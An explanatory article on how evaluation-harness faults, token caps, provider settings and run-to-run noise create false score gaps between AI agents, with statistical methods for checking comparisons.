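# False Differences Between Models in AI Agent Evaluations, and How to Check an Evaluation Before Running It

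## How an agent evaluation produces a score

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, searching a database, or clicking through a website. An agent evaluation gives the agent a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and reports the percentage it completes. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and companies consult them before choosing a model.

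An agent's percentage score depends on more than the model. Separate software, called the evaluation harness, sets up each task, runs the agent on it, grades the outcome and stores the result. Chen (2026) writes in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, "The harness is software, and the score is one of its outputs." A bug in the harness that lowers one model's score more than another's looks like a difference in ability. A gap that does not come from the models being compared is a spurious difference. The hardest spurious differences to catch come from silent errors, which are faults that raise no alarm and produce a believable number.

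The word "harness" has two meanings in this field. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness from the scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, manages the text it can see and decides when it stops. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the scaffold. An agent is a model plus its scaffold, so even a faultless evaluation scores the model and scaffold together.

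### One episode from start to finish

In τ-bench, the benchmark that Chen audited, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. An episode is one attempt by one agent at a task, such as helping a customer who wants to cancel one order and return part of another.

The harness first loads its settings, including which model to call, which provider to use, how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a reply may contain, and how many steps the agent may take. Many of these are flags, which are named settings that turn a behaviour on or off or set its value. If someone mistypes a flag, the harness may use a default for every episode in the run instead of stopping.

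Next the harness fills the environment, meaning the files, databases, websites or containers the agent will act on. The contents of the environment at a given moment are its state. The shop's starting state includes products, customers and the two orders. If either order is missing, no agent can complete the task.

Then the scaffold starts its loop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, breaks the loop into steps. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the task description, the general instructions, the list of tools and the history so far. It sends this to the model and classifies the reply as a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string. It carries out tool calls, handles errors, compresses the history as it grows, and stops after some number of iterations. The scaffold's developers choose how each step works, and those choices affect the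 score.

Every pass through the loop also sends a request over a network to the company that serves the model, and an agent may make dozens of these requests in one episode. The research group Epoch AI tested several providers of the same open models and found refused requests, empty replies, timeouts, and replies cut off before they reached the advertised maximum length.

The episode ends when the agent finishes, the simulated customer leaves, or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens. The transcript now records what the agent, the environment and the customer did. The grader, which is either code or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. It should check the result rather than rely on what the agent says. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent announces a booking, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. In τ-bench, the grader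 compares the database the agent left behind with the one a reference solution would produce. The reference solution is a known correct sequence of actions supplied with the task. The grader also searches the agent's messages for required strings. On a coding benchmark, the grader applies the agent's change to a software project and runs the project's tests, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes.

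Finally, the harness stores each episode's verdict and averages the verdicts. Some episodes never reach the grader, and the score depends on how the harness treats them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. A hypothetical model that solved 330 of those 477 problems would score 69.2% if the harness dropped the other 23 and 66.0% if it counted them as failures. Readers can use the graded fraction, the share of episodes that reached the grader, to judge how large this discrepancy could be.

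### Why a question-and-answer test has fewer places for a fault

A question-and-answer test doesn't need most of these steps. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, needs a template, the question with its four options, some sampling settings and a rule for finding the chosen letter in the reply. It needs no database or loop. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (the setting for randomness in word choice) on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, no more than they varied with an unchanged implementation.

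Even a simple test can produce a badly wrong score if it cuts replies short. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running the model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with different limits on reply length. The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but only 0.08%, or one correct answer, with a limit of 8. Anybody would notice a score that low. The result with a limit of 256 tokens is more troubling because the model scored 51.55%, which could easily pass for the true score of a mediocre model, even though the limit had cut off 59.2% of replies.

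These faults affect agent evaluations more because each episode depends on many requests. Suppose one request in 200 fails and the scaffold does not retry. A test with one request per question loses 0.5% of its questions. An episode of 40 requests has a 0.995^40 chance of finishing without a failure, or about 82%, so about 18% of episodes are lost. A model that needs only 20 requests for the same work loses about 10% of its episodes, even though its requests fail at the same rate.

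### Splitting the observed gap

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) writes a benchmark score as the output of a procedure with six inputs: the test items, the prompting, the decoding (how the model's probabilities become text), the parsing and scoring rule, the model, and noise. For a comparison between two models, a coarser split is enough:

> observed score = true score + systematic error + noise

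The true score is the share of tasks the agent would solve, averaged over infinitely many runs, if the harness worked as its operators intended. Systematic error pushes the score the same way on every run. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines it as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements, and adds that its cause may be unknown. Noise is the variation in score between runs of the same configuration. It persists even at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that a rise from 31% to 33% may be luck when each score comes from a single run.

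Subtracting B's score from A's gives

> observed gap = true gap + (systematic error on A − systematic error on B) + noise

Suppose, with invented figures, that model A can solve 60% of tasks and model B 58%. A writes longer answers, and an output limit that nobody has checked causes a random tenth of them to be marked as failures. B's answers all fit within the limit. A loses a tenth of its successes and scores 54%, while B still scores 58%. The systematic error is −6 points for A and 0 for B, so B appears to lead by 4 points when A is actually ahead by 2.

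Repeating the evaluation makes matters worse, because it increases confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose the benchmark has 500 tasks and each episode is an independent toss of a weighted coin. On one run, the gap has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, so a cautious reader would discount a 4-point lead. Averaged over twenty runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points, and B's lead is nearly six standard deviations from zero. In a real example, *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) traced an overwhelming difference between two models to an output cap that had silently truncated the wordier model's output.

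A fault present for both models leaves the difference between their scores unchanged only if it lowers both scores by the same number of points. That depends on which episodes the fault affects as well as how many.

| What the output limit does | A's score | B's score | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off nothing | 60% | 58% | +2 |
| Voids a random tenth of A's episodes | 54% | 58% | −4 |
| Voids a random tenth of both models' episodes | 54% | 52.2% | +1.8 |
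| Voids a tenth of A's episodes, all on hard tasks where A succeeds one time in five | 58% | 58% | 0 |

Even when the limit cuts off the same share of both models' answers, the gap between their scores shrinks a little, because the model with more successes loses more of them. When long answers occur mostly on hard tasks, model A would have failed most of the voided episodes anyway, so the limit lowers its score by less than the share of its answers that were cut off.

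Real faults fall at various points along this range. In tests of computer-using agents, *PreAct* (2026) found four tasks that failed on all five repeats with both Claude and Gemini, for reasons such as out-of-date readings from the phone's status bar. If both models could otherwise have done those tasks, the failures lower both scores without changing the gap between them. Chen's audit found a fault that raised scores instead. Correcting it lowered each agent's success rate by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent scored highest. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a vendor's blog post, gives a second-hand account of a fault whose effect depended on a model's habits. A newer model had started adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the model's apparent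 improvement disappeared after an engineer fixed the defect.

Comparing a model with itself shows the problem more clearly, because the true gap is zero. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) scored each of their models on one half of a set of prompt variants and again on the other half. A comparison that pooled results across two prompt settings falsely declared a winner in 18.7% of these splits, and a stricter method that kept the settings apart did so in 3.6%. Li and Ni point out that more test items would not help when the two sides of a comparison were tested under different configurations.

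### Fault, choice and chance

Because a true score is defined partly by what the operators intended, the same code can produce a false difference or a real one. If the output limit in the example is a forgotten default, it is a fault. If the operators want to know which model solves more tasks within a fixed token budget, the limit is a deliberate choice, A's cut-off answers are real failures, and B does lead by 4 points.

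Li and Ni give a rule for classifying a setting before looking at any results. If evaluators name the setting when they publish the result, as in "accuracy with two worked examples in the prompt", it is part of the question, and each of its values needs its own comparison. If they don't name it and any value could replace any other, as with the order of the answer options, it counts as noise and they should average over it. When in doubt, Li and Ni treat the setting as part of the question. A harness fault fits neither category, because nobody would knowingly publish it with the score and averaging does not remove it.

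Li and Ni's data show how much a choice in an evaluation's setup can change its result. On a set of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, the model Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 with two. Averaging the two settings put Qwen ahead by 6.4 and hid the reversal. Nothing in the harness had broken, but when Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation, instead of as text in front of the question, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89. The original format was a choice if the aim was to study how models cope with that format, but close to a fault if the aim was to find out which model learns better from examples. I doubt that any rule can settle such cases without taking the evaluation's purpose into account.

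Evaluators agree more about grading. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that output scoring should always be comparable across models, while the goal determines how strict the conditions for producing those outputs should be. OpenAI similarly distinguishes controlled comparisons, which keep tasks, scoring and budget fixed, from tests of a system's best performance, which give it the strongest credible setup. Evaluators still disagree about whether a common scaffold is fair to every model.

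Chance is in principle the easiest of the three to identify, because it averages out over repeated runs. However, repeated runs are not always independent. Anthropic notes that a shared limit, such as too little memory, can cause several episodes to fail together. These failures may look random, but twenty more runs on the same machine will reproduce them.

### Repeatability and correctness

A score is repeatable if the same setup produces it again, and correct if it is close to the true score. JCGM's term *measurement repeatability* covers only the first property. Its *repeatability condition of measurement* lists what must stay the same across repeats made over a short period: the procedure, the operators, the measuring system, the operating conditions and the place. A fault in any of these affects every repeat, so a perfectly repeatable score, such as Model A's 54%, can still be incorrect.

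Repeated runs can get similar scores because of how the grader works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a pass-or-fail test gives the same score to very different courses of action, so similar scores across runs show that the scoring is stable but are little evidence that the agent behaves the same way each time.

To check that a grader is correct, evaluators need to compare its verdicts with ones they already know are right. Nobody knows a new model's true score in advance, but evaluators do know the right verdict for certain made-up episodes. Chen's audit includes three such checks. The grader must pass the reference solution, and it must accept a permitted alternative spelling of a required output. It must also fail both an episode in which the agent accomplishes nothing and one in which the agent says the required words without making the required changes to the database.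 A grader that gets any of these wrong will make the same mistake on every repeat, so more runs with real models would not reveal it.

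## How much scores change when nothing is changed

Evaluators need to know how much scores vary between runs of the same configuration before they attribute a surprising score to the harness. A 3-point drop after a software update is strong evidence of a fault if repeated runs usually agree to within half a point, but weak evidence if they usually differ by 4 points.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between repeated runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and the larger Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. They ran each of the six agents ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 episodes. For the same agent at the same temperature, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2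 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Much of this variation comes from problems that an agent solves only sometimes. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were inconsistent on more than a third of the problems.

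Averaging over 500 problems hides most of the noise in any one of them. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six coding agents 52 times on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the delivered programs by how often they ranked a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one. Leaving out runs that broke the task's rules, the typical standard deviation within one agent was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst agents were only 0.0095 apart. When two agents on the same model were compared by three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws. Almost all of the variation arose while the agents worked, since rebuilding and rescoring a delivered program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

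### Where the noise comes from

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software serving it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Identical requests often produce different replies even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and the replies should be identical.

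Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's reply therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

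Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After Thinking Machines modified the code to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies matched. In a separate speed test, the modified code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar remedy for SGLang, a program for serving models on one's own machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also change replies. Evaluators who use a model through someone else's servers can't control the batching,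 the code or the chips. Memory limits and the time of day can also change scores.

In a long episode, a tiny early difference can change the result. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a problem from Django, a framework for building websites. The outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it looked only in the file where it expected the code to be, and later put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the problem. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, even though the harness had reset the software to the same state each time.

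Runs that diverge early can still reach the same outcome, because many problems can be solved in more than one way. Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 49.1% of problems on all five attempts, although its runs also diverged early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* suggests that longer tasks will amplify the noise, which is plausible, but its experiments do not isolate the effect of length.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to reduce this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it delayed the first difference between two runs. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of that difference moved from token 5 to token 56. But the standard deviation of the scores did not fall for any of the six agents, and it rose for four. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives another reason not to change the temperature. At temperature 0, a true-or-false question that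 the model would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% question becomes one it always gets wrong. Variation between repeats becomes variation between questions, which repeats cannot reduce. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions triples. Even deterministic software would only repeat one of the possible runs, and the score from that run might be unusually high.

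### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error of a score estimates how far the score would typically move if evaluators could repeat the whole measurement. Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of similar tasks. For one attempt at each of n tasks and a pass rate p, the formula is

> standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent solves 60% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 55.7% to 64.3%. With 89 tasks and the same score, the standard error is 5.2 points.

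These figures are larger than the standard deviations between runs of SWE-bench Verified because they also include variation from which tasks happened to be chosen for the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise and calls the variation in a model's answers prediction noise. Running each task K times divides the variance from prediction noise by K but doesn't change data noise. Miller calculates that if task difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more tasks.

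Whether data noise matters depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar tasks. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When looking for a harness fault, benchmark accuracy is usually the one that matters, because both runs use the same tasks and the choice of tasks cannot explain a change between them. In that case, the simple formula above is too cautious.

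Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, in which the odds of success depend on the language model's ability and each question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a common distribution. They tested the method on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It also separates variation across repeated attempts at the same question from differences between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example of two sets of questions with average scores of about 83%. The models answer the questions about tables of data more consistently than those about logical fallacies. The estimated difficulties can also help identify faulty questions.

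### Repeats of one task are a cluster

Five attempts at each of 89 tasks make 445 episodes, but they don't carry as much information as single attempts at 445 different tasks. If an agent fails a hard task once, it will probably fail it again. Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster. When each task has K attempts and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, the standard error becomes

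> standard error = √(p(1 − p)/(nK) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ))

For a pass rate of 65%, the standard error is 2.3 points if the 445 episodes are independent (ρ = 0). It rises to 3.9 points with a correlation of 0.5 and to 4.6 points with a correlation of 0.8.

Those correlations come from the public leaderboard data for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks with at least five attempts per task. The data cover 52,104 attempts, and attempts at the same task typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.8. Treating every attempt as independent makes the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. When attempts are grouped by task and the analysis corrects for making many comparisons, 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking differ by no more than chance could explain. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all score between 62% and 67%. About three quarters of all 325 possible pairs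 do differ significantly, so the ranking is still informative, but it is little help in judging whether the sixth-place agent is better than the seventh. The main obstacle is the small number of tasks, so running the same 89 more often would help only a little.

The top scores on newer versions of Terminal-Bench are also too close to tell apart. The first two entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard score 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0. The first two on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks, score 34.4% and 33.8%, a gap of less than half a task.

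### Comparing two models task by task

Evaluators can get a more precise comparison from the same episodes by looking at each task separately. Two models tend to find the same tasks hard, so subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task removes much of the variation in difficulty. This is a paired comparison. If Cov(A, B) is the covariance between the two scores, which is positive when they rise and fall together, then

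> variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × Cov(A, B)

Suppose model A solves 300 of 500 tasks and model B solves 290. If we treat the results as unrelated samples, the gap is 2 points with a standard error of 3.1. If A alone solved 50 tasks and B alone solved 40, the paired standard error is 1.9 points, and the gap could still easily be chance. If A alone solved 15 and B alone solved 5, the paired standard error is 0.9 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. The overall scores are the same in both cases. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, nobody can recover the paired comparison from two published averages, so the harness has to store the result of every task.

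A small benchmark also limits which gaps a paired test can detect. When two models each make one attempt per task, only tasks that one solves and the other doesn't count towards the test. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact test at the 5% level needs at least six such tasks, all favouring the same model. If the models were equally good, five such tasks would all favour the same model 6.25% of the time, and six would about 3.1% of the time. Six tasks out of 60 is 10 points, so no smaller gap can reach significance on a 60-task benchmark. Running more attempts per task doesn't solve this if evaluators count each attempt as a new task, because attempts at the same task are correlated. *Harness or Model?* (2026) adjusts its paired test for this correlation. A simpler way is to average each model's attempts on a task before subtracting one model's score from the other's.

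### Entering one model twice

All these formulas rest on assumptions about where the variation comes from. Evaluators can check these assumptions with an A/A test, in which they enter one configuration twice as if it were two models. Any gap between the two scores comes from noise or from the harness treating the two entries differently.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a test in which researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, without telling its operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was within the margins of error, about 20 points each way, but a reader who looked only at the ranks would have concluded that one model was better than the other.

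If a gap in an A/A test is larger than noise can explain, the two entries probably did not get the same treatment. One may have run on a different server or started with files that the other left behind. But a single significant result doesn't prove this, because a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about once in twenty tries when nothing is wrong. Comparing more quantities makes a false alarm more likely. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, split repeated runs of the same coding agents into random halves and compared the halves on six measures of behaviour, such as the number of actions taken and tests run. At least one measure differed significantly in 30.5% of the splits, but three or more did so in only 0.8%.

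Splitting existing repeats requires no new runs, but it checks less than entering the configuration twice from the start. Both halves share the same settings file, model name and path through the harness, so splitting them cannot reveal a mistake in how the harness sets up a second entry. A full second entry costs as much as any other run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares scaffolds, calls a rerun the cheapest control and says most comparisons leave it out.

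An A/A test can come out clean even when the scores are wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) had a judge compare two samples from one model on 220 prompts and found an average difference of −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The expected difference is zero however biased the judge is, because the bias affects both samples equally. Similarly, an output limit that cuts off a tenth of a model's answers will cut off about a tenth in both copies, so the test won't reveal the problem. The test also can't show whether the harness would detect a real difference. Checking that requires a positive control, which is a pair of entries with a known difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists both a positive control and the A/A test.

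### Why more repeats can strengthen a false result

Repeating runs is the right way to deal with noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, evaluators need about 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points, and about 36 for a difference of 1 point. But repeating runs also increases confidence in a gap caused by a fault in the evaluation, as in the earlier example of the unchecked output limit.

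Suppose two models are equally good, but a wrong setting costs model A 2 points on every run. With the same standard deviation, the chance that a test at the 5% level declares B the better model grows with the number of runs:

| Runs per model | Standard error of the gap | Chance of declaring B better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 15% |
| 4 | 1.1 points | 47% |
| 9 | 0.7 points | 81% |
| 36 | 0.35 points | over 99% |

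Without the fault, the chance would be 2.5% in every row.

Scores can be stable across repeated runs even when a setting has changed them greatly. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent ten times at each of two temperatures. At the recommended temperature of 1.0, it averaged 31.4%, with every run between 28.8% and 32.4%. At temperature 0, it averaged 20.4%, with every run between 18.2% and 21.4%. They changed the temperature on purpose, but if a harness had reset it to 0 by mistake, ten repeats would have agreed closely on a score 11 points too low.

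A fault that affects episodes at random, as the output limit did in the earlier example, still does not average out, because it can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse.

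## Wrong settings and limits that hit one model harder

Giving every model the same settings, as evaluators usually do to make a comparison fair, can still lower one model's score more than another's. The harness may pass a setting to one provider but not the other, or a provider may accept the setting but ignore it. A limit may apply to both models but affect only the one that writes more.

### An output cap on one of two critics

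Otterson traced one false result to an output cap. The study tested whether a model from another company is better at finding gaps in a model's software tests than the model itself. It used mutation testing, in which a program plants small defects, called mutants, in working code. A set of tests kills a mutant if at least one test fails on the defective code. Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote tests for each of five Python modules. A critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then received the list of surviving mutants and wrote more tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. A test runner determined which mutants had died, so no model judged another's work.

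The first analysis found 217 mutants that died only with the GPT critic and none that died only with the Claude critic. If neither critic were better, each of these mutants would be equally likely to die only with GPT or only with Claude, and the chance of all 217 dying with the same critic would be 2 × 0.5²¹⁷, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. This calculation overstates the evidence because mutants in the same module are not independent, but the result still looked overwhelming.

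The gap came from the harness, which limited every Claude reply to 16,000 output tokens but set no limit on GPT's. Claude also wrote much longer replies than GPT. On a module from `packaging`, a widely used Python library, both of the Claude critic's rounds stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens. The harness rejected the unfinished tests, with notes that seemed to describe a different problem, and recorded zero kills. This module supplied 32 of the 217 mutants. The cap had also spoiled the Claude critic's run on the module that supplied the other 185.

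Otterson raised the cap to 32,000 tokens, made the harness report any reply that reached it, and repeated the affected runs. On the packaging module, both critics now killed 68 of 69 mutants. The module that accounted for the other 185 dropped out of the comparison because four reruns ended in a deadlock. That left 5 mutants, all in one module, that only the GPT critic killed, and none that only the Claude critic killed. The same calculation now gives 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the 5% threshold that Otterson had set in advance.

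The cap had also made the benefit of using the Claude critic over no critic look smaller. Before the correction, Otterson found 79 mutants killed only with the critic and 5 killed only without it. After the correction, the counts were 105 and 0. Some of that change may be chance, since the reruns started from newly written tests.

No automatic check caught the fault. Otterson had added a dry run and a planted test that caught other errors, but a truncated reply did not cause a crash and left only a believable rejection note. An adversarial review of the completed analysis found the fault after all the runs had finished, by examining why those rounds had failed.

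This is a small study, and the corrected result doesn't show that the critics are equally good. Three of the five modules came from Otterson's own repositories, and each arrangement ran only once per module. On three of the four modules left in the comparison, both critics killed at least 98.6% of the mutants, so there was almost no room for a difference to appear. The starting tests also varied, with five sets written for the same module killing between 50 and 168 mutants. Otterson therefore can't rule out that chance contributed to the original gap, but the cap is by far the most likely main cause because replies stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens.

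In a second experiment, Otterson gave both critics the same starting tests in each of 20 comparisons, spread over four modules. The Claude critic wrote 678,564 output tokens and the GPT critic 100,545. Claude reached the new 32,000-token cap three times. In one of these cases, it broke a formatting rule in its first round, hit the cap in its second and killed nothing, while the GPT critic killed 39 of the 40 remaining mutants. The GPT critic killed 66 more mutants than Claude overall, and 39 of those came from this comparison. Averaged over the modules, the GPT critic's kill rate on the surviving mutants was 17.8 percentage points higher, or 12.9 points higher without this comparison. Otterson kept it in the main result because the experiment measured how the two configurations perform in use, including their failures. The harness still checks for truncation only where it sets a cap, so it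 would miss a GPT reply that OpenAI's servers had cut short.

Other harnesses have the same asymmetry. The code behind *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) sends a cap of 8,192 tokens to one service and no cap to another. Nothing suggests that this changed a result there, but readers could not detect the difference from the scores alone.

### Limits that only one model reaches

A limit can create a false gap between two models even when the harness applies it to both. The drop in a model's score equals its score without the limit multiplied by the share of its would-be successes that the limit cuts off. Suppose two agents would each solve 60% of tasks, but a forgotten default stops every episode after 50 steps. The first agent reads several files per step, while the second reads one and so tends to need more steps. If 2% of the first agent's would-be successes and 15% of the second's need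 more than 50 steps, the agents score 58.8% and 51.0%, a false gap of 7.8 points.

Output limits most affect models that reason at length before they answer, because the reasoning and the answer usually count toward the same limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, used all of its tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4% on school mathematics. With reasoning off, it scored the 51.55% mentioned earlier at the same limit. With reasoning still off and a limit of 512 tokens, only 3.0% of replies were cut off and the score rose to 92.04%.

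Even two versions of one model can reach a limit at different rates. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared two training methods on a small Qwen model, limiting its reasoning to 2,048 tokens. On one set of mathematics questions, the limit cut off 25.7% of the reasoning from the model trained with one method and 12.5% from the other. The comparison therefore mixes answer quality with the truncation rate, and the paper presents it as descriptive only.

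A generous token limit removes most of the problem. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 of 45,000 replies from three models reached a limit of 65,536 tokens. At least 25 of those 31 ended in exact repetition, so a higher limit probably would not have helped them. Evaluators should not choose a limit by looking at only one model, because reply lengths can differ widely between models. In the same data, 99% of replies from the model labelled 70B ended within 2,039 tokens, compared with 18,096 tokens for the one labelled Nano and 22,804 for the one labelled Super.

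Raising the token limit does not always help. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, tested models from six providers on a question-guessing game. At its highest reasoning level, Gemini 3.8 Flash used between 30,000 and 61,000 reasoning tokens on a single request and reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing the answer. With a higher limit, it only reasoned for longer, so Potash ran Gemini at the medium level and the other models at high.

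A model can't adjust its reply to fit a limit it isn't shown. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding models, notes that the usual output cap is invisible to the model and just cuts off the reply. Showing the model its budget requires a separate option, such as one Anthropic offers. To compare models at the same limit, *GVS5H* cut stored replies to 128,000 tokens and graded them again. This method can show how much a lower limit would have reduced scores, but it can't show what a model would have written under a higher one.

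Evaluators who set no token limit may still be comparing models under different ones, because the provider or the scaffold sometimes sets its own. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, allowed 32,768 output tokens for every model except Muse Glimmer 30B, whose provider permits only 16,384. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, one of the five scaffolds allows Claude models 64,000 tokens and all other models 32,000.

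### Reasoning switches and ignored parameters

Providers don't offer the same controls over how much a model reasons. Potash found these options:

| Provider | Control over reasoning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Adaptive reasoning, with effort from low to max |
| OpenAI | Effort from minimal to high |
| Google | Low, medium or high |
| xAI | Effort from low to xhigh |
| Z.ai | On or off |
| Moonshot | None |

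A harness with a single "reasoning: high" setting has to translate it for each provider, and the translations may not be equivalent. Potash ran the questioner in the game at each provider's high setting, except for Gemini, and reported the resulting token usage.

Translation can also fail silently. Google replaced a numerical reasoning budget with the three levels in the table. If a harness sends only the old budget, Gemini runs at its default level and returns no error. Claude Opus 5, however, returns an error for an outdated reasoning switch. Potash's program removes any parameter that a provider rejects and records the removal with the results, but it can miss a parameter that a provider ignores without returning an error.

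Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar fault. Epoch AI called the open model gpt-oss-120B through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. When OpenRouter forwarded them to Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning level did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI could see the fault because it had tested all three, but an evaluator who ran only the highest level would have seen just one plausible score.

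Default settings can also make a comparison unequal. Of the 11 models in *EngTrace*, seven reason by default, three reason only when asked, and one has no reasoning mode. A table of scores at default settings would compare models that reasoned with models that didn't. *EngTrace* reports its main results after setting those three to medium reasoning effort. Scaffolds have their own defaults too. One scaffold in *V³AST-Bench* requests medium effort from GPT-5.5 but low effort from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, while another doesn't request an effort level. A reader could mistake the effect of lower effort for a weakness in the newer model.

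Temperature causes similar trouble. Three of the six models in Potash's study reject or ignore the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a study of document retrieval, set the temperature to 0 for the OpenAI models that allowed it, but ran Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 at their defaults because they don't accept a temperature setting. Any difference in how consistently the models answered could therefore come from the settings. Evaluators can't always tell from a model's name whether it accepts a temperature. *Privacy Conductor* lists GPT-5.4 among the models that do, but *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, which called it through Microsoft's Azure service, reports that it rejects the parameter.

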